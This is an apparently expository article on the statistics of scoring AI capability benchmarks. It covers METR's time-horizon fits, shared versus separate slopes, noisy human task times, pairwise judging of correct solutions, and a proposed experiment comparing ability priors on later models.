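A prior that pulls slopes toward zero stretches the scale, but ordinary shrinkage, which uses a prior on ability, compresses it. Suppose the scorer keeps the slope at 0.8 and instead puts a normal prior on the logarithm of the horizon, centred on 1 hour with a standard deviation of one doubling. The strong model's MAP estimate is then 6.1 hours, compared with 8 hours under maximum likelihood and 9.6 hours with the flattened slope.

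The penalty on the slope also leaves the estimated horizon infinite when a model succeeds at every task, whereas a prior on the horizon would keep it finite.

The strength of the penalty at C = 10 depends on how the program scales the log likelihood, which METR's formula doesn't specify. If the program had summed the log likelihood over all 228 tasks, the penalty would have had almost no effect. The reported changes are large enough to suggest that it took the average instead, which would have given the data only about as much weight as ten attempts.

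The mistake affected individual scores more than the trend. The horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR now puts at 12 hours. A 20% cut in the latest figure removes about a third of one doubling.

### When better answers lower the score

Even without a penalty, a strong model's horizon still depends heavily on the slope of its fitted curve. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. It replaced the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

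The likelihood severely penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, the log likelihood falls by 6.9, ten times as much as for a failure at 50%. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fit reduces the penalty for these failures by flattening the curve. For most models, the results on longer tasks limit how flat the curve can get. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the end of the suite, which had few longer tasks and none over 30 hours.

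Improvement on hard tasks can have a similar side effect. METR pointed out in January 2026 that a model can end up with a lower 80% horizon after getting better at tasks it usually fails, because the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve cannot move independently. METR considered a more flexible curve but had too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

### One slope for every model

METR saw no good reason to pull slopes toward zero, but thought it might make sense to pull them toward their average. Empirical Bayes does the same with abilities.

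To test it, METR removed one model's attempts on one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the remaining data, and predicted the missing results. It repeated this for every combination of model and family. Predictions kept improving as METR pulled the models' slopes harder toward their average, so it gave all models the same slope. Of about a dozen methods, this one predicted the held-out results best, by both squared error and likelihood.

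METR's figures imply that using the same slope for every model lowers the 50% horizon of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises its 80% horizon from about 1.2 hours to 1.6. The shared slope makes this model's curve steeper by pulling its slope toward the average, whereas the penalty had flattened the curve by pulling its slope toward zero.

It also largely removes the odd result from the previous test. If the slope is fixed, the horizon depends only on the model's weighted total of successes, so an extra success on any task raises it. The curves of different models then never cross, so the model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer 80% horizon.

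Using a shared slope assumes that every model's success falls equally fast as tasks get longer. If a new model's true slope is 0.6 and its horizon is 9.6 hours, scoring it with a shared slope of 0.8 gives 8 hours on the tasks in the example. The shared slope does better on the held-out tests on average across all models, but that is weaker evidence about a new model unlike the rest. METR's published horizons still use a separate slope for each model.

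### The bend between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison in October 2026 with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on four measures of accuracy, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 resulting scores. The exception was the score that focuses on the 50% horizon and weights every task equally. That score is close to what people read off METR's chart, so the evidence for the shared slope is somewhat weaker for the horizons on the chart than for success rates in general.

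Their own models keep the shared slope but drop the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

log odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

The function f is a smooth curve that never decreases and is the same for all the AI systems. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

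METR had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which requires many more parameters.

In the second of their two models, each task's difficulty can differ from the value predicted from its human time. The model puts no prior on the AI systems' abilities, but it assumes that these differences are normally distributed around zero, which shrinks task difficulties toward the predicted values. When every system fails a long task, its estimated difficulty therefore depends heavily on its human time. In the safety benchmarks, by contrast, a standard normal prior pulled the difficulty of such items toward zero, regardless of what was known about them.

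This model also allows for similarity between a system's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence about a system than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Both of their models scored better than the straight line on all the measures they report. But most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves nearly coincide with those from the straight line, so their scores hardly change.

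Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. Readers can therefore treat METR's chart as a chart of ability on an ordinary IRT scale, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful.

### Overestimated task lengths

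The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where no one completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more in the expanded suite had measured human times.

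Some tasks are among the longest only because their times were overestimated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than their labels. The same reasoning justifies shrinking a lucky examinee's score. METR fits its curve to the uncorrected labels, which tends to make the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

To estimate the error, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.6. With the shared slope, the correction reduced it by only 6%, from about 8.4 hours to 7.9. Noise in task lengths tends to flatten a fitted curve, much as the penalty did. A slope estimated from all the models probably limits how far one model's curve can flatten.

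The extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours long reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

### How much the latest scores can bear

METR's checks give a wide range of 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6:

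| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Separate slope, no effective penalty | 12.0 hours |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours |
| Separate slope, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular curve. Across the methods it considered reasonable, this model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

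The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public machine learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

Most of these changes lower the top score, but the choice of tasks creates far more uncertainty than the choice of curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model, so the 20% error from the penalty is small by comparison.

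METR's human times average only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

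Adding tasks can change the growth rate more. The January 2026 expansion shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

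On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the assessment adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continues on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, but the models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

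A 40-hour work week is longer than any task in the previous suite, so a score that high would have been extrapolated from the fitted slope. The longer tasks can show where these models start to fail. But the lengths of these tasks are partly estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian caution that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again there, a small improvement in ability would again look like a large jump in the horizon.

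## Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Researchers can test whether scores understate new AI models by treating recent models as if nobody had evaluated them yet. They estimate a recent model's ability using what they know about older models, then compare the estimate with the recent model's results on harder questions. The adaptive-testing studies mostly split their models at random, so the strongest models were rarely outside the calibration group. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 split models by release date or strength.

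### A baseline with complete shrinkage

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies benchmark items that have become too easy for new models. It groups models by the half-year in which they were released. Seven or eight models from one half-year serve as references, and eight from the next are the targets. An item counts as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The prediction methods use only transcripts (records of a model's reasoning, actions and answer) in which a model solved a saturated item. The remaining, harder items measure each target's true ability. The main results cover 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

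The methods are given only correct answers, so the study's baseline leaves the answers out and assigns each target the mean ability of the references. This is complete shrinkage, the same as setting reliability to zero in the shrinkage formula. The baseline's mean squared error was 1.37, which means a typical error of about 1.2 units of ability.

Most of that error probably comes from understating the targets' abilities. In coding, for example, the study's published ability estimates average 0.3 for the references from late 2025 and 1.3 for the targets from early 2026. All eight targets are above the references' average. The gap between the two averages accounts for about nine tenths of the squared error that these estimates imply, and differences between the targets account for the rest.

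The baseline understates strong models much more than MAP or EAP scoring does, though. Suppose a model correctly answers 100 items, each with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1. Under a standard normal prior, its MAP estimate is 2.6, while the baseline gives it 0. The figure of 1.37 therefore measures how far new models had moved from the old average, not how much an ordinary Bayesian score would have understated them.

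### Comparing correct solutions

The most accurate method in the study, pairwise judging, uses differences between correct solutions. It works in four steps:

1. A language model acts as the judge. It reads two models' correct solutions to the same item and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders.
2. Comparisons between references, whose abilities are known, show how strongly the judge's preferences depend on a difference in ability. The result is a slope, k, for each benchmark.
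3. The target's wins and losses against each reference give an estimate of its ability: reference's ability + log((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) / k.
4. A weighted average combines these estimates with a normal prior that has the references' mean and variance.

For example, if k is 1.5 and the target wins 150 of 200 comparisons, the third step places it 0.72 above that reference.

Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, about one fifth of the baseline's. The improvement was largest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. The error also fell in science and mathematics, but the study's significance test, which accounts for each method's uncertainty, showed no clear advantage over the baseline there.

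Part of the improvement may come from the definition of saturation. Weaker references and some targets still fail items that the three strongest references solved. When the study kept only items that every reference and target had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In science it was slightly worse than the baseline. (This change also moved items into the harder set, so it altered the measured abilities too.)

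The fourth step contains ordinary shrinkage, and none of the study's robustness checks removes it. The shrinkage is stronger when the comparisons are less precise. In the coding example, the references' variance is about 0.7, so the prior contributes 1.4 units of information. If the comparisons contribute 14 units of information, a target one unit above the references' mean would score about 0.09 too low. If they contribute 1.4, it would score 0.5 too low.

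Some indirect evidence suggests that this prior did little harm. Shrinkage should make squared error grow as targets get further above the references, but the error of pairwise judging showed no clear trend with a target's lead over the strongest reference in any of the four areas. The errors of all the other methods increased with that lead. With so few targets, a modest trend could have gone unnoticed.

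In coding, pairwise judging also beat the baseline on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judges couldn't see any model's reasoning in that test.

### When the judges misread a new kind of model

Pairwise judging badly underestimated the first reasoning models. The study used references and judges from late 2024 to predict the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three models without extended reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, for which the predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low.

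The prior cannot explain all of this error, even though the references were much weaker than the reasoning models. The baseline, which assigns every target the references' mean, had an error of 3.41 over all eight targets, so its error on the five reasoning models alone was at most 5.46. Pairwise judging had a larger error on those five. All five of its predictions were too low, so at least one must have been below the references' mean. The prior is centred on that mean, so it can only have raised that prediction.

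The judges caused at least part of the error. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, although the difference could be due to chance. Adding more transcripts might not help, because a judge with a consistent bias would repeat it. In some of the study's tests, accuracy got worse as items were added, the opposite of what happens with ordinary shrinkage.

Removing the pull toward the references can make errors larger. Another method in the study used regression to predict ability from features such as a transcript's length and how often it contained words of doubt. For the same eight mathematics targets, this extrapolation had a mean squared error of 578, a typical error of 24 units, which was much worse than complete shrinkage.

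### Why strong references matter most

The study also removed references from either end of the ability range. Removing the strongest hurt pairwise judging far more than removing the weakest.

The coding estimates show why this is likely for any method that relies on the references' mean. The eight references from late 2025 average 0.3, which falls to −0.1 without the three strongest and rises to 0.9 without the three weakest. The targets average 1.3, so dropping weak references brings the prior's mean closer to theirs. Strong references are also closer to the targets' level, so the method extrapolates less.

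Older references had a similar effect. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the preceding half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. But the error grew about as much when the targets were older than the references as when they were newer. Shrinkage could produce this pattern, but squared errors don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

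### Predicting the top of a leaderboard from the bottom

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways to predict a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. In one test, they randomly divided the models into sources, whose answers to every question were available, and targets, whose accuracy was predicted. In the other, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%.

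*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks, using 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. The table gives the average absolute errors, in percentage points, for four methods that both studies tested.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues, random split | Zhang and colleagues, stronger targets | Bowyer and colleagues, random split | Bowyer and colleagues, stronger targets |
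|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random question sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Sample accuracy with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, went from one of the best methods to one of the worst. Plain accuracy on random questions hardly changed, because it doesn't use the source models.

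Kelley's regressed score suggests one reason why predictions for stronger models can be too low. A regression that predicts accuracy on the full benchmark from accuracy on a sample of its questions has a slope equal to the sample score's reliability among the source models. Suppose those models' full-benchmark accuracies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 50 questions, the reliability is 0.42, so a new model that gets 70% on the sample receives a prediction of 58%. With 200 questions, the reliability is 0.74 and the prediction is 65%.

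In the real data, longer tests helped much less than this. For the regression in the table, Zhang and colleagues found an error of 12.8 points with 50 questions and 11.1 with 200, so something other than sampling noise must explain much of the failure. One likely cause is that the regression learns which questions separate weak models from one another, and those questions may be of little use for predicting how strong models score.

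The rankings in Bowyer and colleagues' results support this explanation. Uniform shrinkage would have left the ranking unchanged, but Kendall's correlation between predicted and true scores fell from 0.78 to 0.46 for the same regression. For random questions, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

Both papers report absolute errors, which don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. However, the ratio of root mean square error to average absolute error suggests that the regression's errors were largely a shared shift. This ratio is about 1.25 for normally distributed errors centred on zero, and 1 if every error has the same size. In Bowyer and colleagues' results for this regression, it was 1.28 on the random split and 1.08 for the stronger targets. Predictions for most of the stronger targets were therefore probably off by a similar amount, and regression toward weaker models suggests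 that they were too low.

As Bowyer and colleagues describe them, the IRT methods estimate the new model's ability by maximum likelihood, with fixed item parameters and no ability prior. When Zhang and colleagues tested the IRT prediction on its own with 200 questions, its error was 1.3 points on the random split and 3.0 points for stronger targets. For those stronger targets, random questions gave an error of 2.0 points. A prior on the new model's ability can't explain the IRT prediction's larger error for stronger targets, which suggests that the item parameters or the assumed curve fit strong models less well.

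The correction in the last row of the table avoids much of the problem. For each target, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) fits a regression that predicts its answer to each question from the source models' answers. It then calculates

estimate = sample accuracy + (1 − n/N) × (predicted accuracy on unused questions − predicted accuracy on sample questions)

where n is the number of questions in the sample and N the number in the benchmark. If the predictions are ten points too low on both sets of questions, the error cancels. The method still did better than random questions for stronger targets, but the advantage shrank from 30% to 13% in Zhang and colleagues' results.

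An unfamiliar developer seems to affect prediction error less than a difference in strength does. When Bowyer and colleagues withheld an entire family of models, the regression's error rose only from 1.9 to 2.0 points. When they drew the source models from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half, the error for the strongest models fell from 10.5 to 7.4 points, which fits the finding about strong references.

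### A few results from the new model

Collecting more results from the new model weakens the pull of its ability score toward the older models' mean, whereas adding more older models to the data only makes the estimate of that mean more precise.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and one, five or ten of each new model's own scores. Their data cover 84 models and 133 benchmarks but include only 23% of the possible scores. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores by describing each model and benchmark with an overall level and two further factors.

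The typical error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a small evaluation of the new model helps more than adding older models. However, this comparison varies only the number of new scores, so it doesn't show how much more the evaluation helps.

They also exaggerate the improvement, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. A model in this data has 31 scores on average. If ten are revealed, the median over all 31 is the sixth smallest of the 21 actual prediction errors. If the errors are roughly normal, the medians for the hidden scores alone would be about 9.5, 6 and 5 points. The first few results still clearly improve the predictions, but going from five to ten helps much less than it appears to.

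Shrinkage probably explains little of the error in predictions from one score. BenchPress uses a squared penalty of 0.1, and the usual form of this method multiplies a model's overall level from k scores by k/(k + 0.1), which is 0.91 for one score and 0.98 for five. The larger problem is that a model's score on one benchmark is weak evidence of its strengths on the others.

In a separate test, data from the middle third of models by age predicted the newest third better than data from the oldest third did. Recent models are therefore worth adding, even if adding many old ones is not worthwhile. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also say that their method isn't designed to predict a stronger model when the data contain no comparable one.

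### An experiment that would isolate the prior

These studies show that predictions from weaker models can be badly wrong, but none of them changes the ability prior while keeping the items and answers the same. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* does this with simulated examinees, although they come from the population that the prior describes. Those who answered every item correctly had an average true ability of 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, while EAP gave 0.932, MAP 0.957 and ML 1.000. All three estimates were too high because a perfect score is partly luck, and EAP, which pulls scores most strongly toward the prior, was the most accurate. Whether the same is true of a new AI model depends on how far its ability is above that of the older models.

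An experiment on real models could answer this in five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and calibrate the items only on models released before it. Set these models' mean ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.
2. Collect later models' answers to the whole item bank. Reserve half of the items for measuring true ability, and draw tests of 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 items from the other half.
3. Score every test with the old item parameters under several rules: Warm's method, MAP and EAP with a standard normal prior, a wide normal prior, a heavy-tailed prior, and a prior fitted to the older models.
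4. Recalibrate the items on all the models, then rescale so that the older models again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Use the reserved items and Warm's method to estimate the later models' true abilities.
5. Report each rule's average error with its sign, along with how much of the true differences between later models it recovers.

Without the rescaling in the fourth step, adding stronger models to a calibration would move zero upward and make every model appear weaker.

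Comparing MAP with Warm's method on the same answers isolates most of the prior's effect. Comparing Warm's estimates under the old and new item parameters isolates the effect of miscalibration. Test length should also affect the two errors differently. The table shows expected scores for a model with a true ability of 4 on items with discrimination 1 and a true difficulty of 3. The last two columns use the old calibration's difficulty of 2.5.

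| Items | Correct difficulty, standard normal prior | Difficulty too low, no prior | Difficulty too low, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.27 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| 50 | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| 200 | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.98 | 3.50 | 3.48 |

Only the prior's effect fades as the test gets longer. The errors can also offset each other. If the old calibration had recorded the difficulty as 3.5 instead, the 50-item score under the standard normal prior would be 4.11, and a researcher who looked only at the final score would notice neither error.

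One test per model wouldn't be enough, because with 50 of these items the ML estimate has a standard error of 0.32, about as large as the prior's effect of 0.35. Averaging over many random tests from the same bank would reduce this noise. The experiment should also use several cutoff dates, since a single one might coincide with a change like the arrival of reasoning models.

The recalibrated scale would be least certain at the top, because the new difficulty of any item that no older model solved depends entirely on a few later models. The saturation study's item parameters come from a fit that already includes the targets, so it tests predictions of ability but not scoring with an old calibration.

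Parts of the design already exist. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026), which covers multilingual benchmarks, uses the ten most recent of 39 model configurations as targets and removes older relatives of those targets from the sources. Its date split would suit this experiment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues check their item parameters by estimating them separately on two halves of their models. Splitting the models by date would show whether the parameters hold for later models. The regular refits that Hofmann and colleagues recommend would supply the new scale.

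No published study seems to have combined these parts to compare several ability priors on later AI models. A first study might not require new model runs, because the leaderboard data that Bowyer and colleagues used contain question-level results for 448 models on seven benchmarks. Researchers could add release dates and rescore the existing answers.
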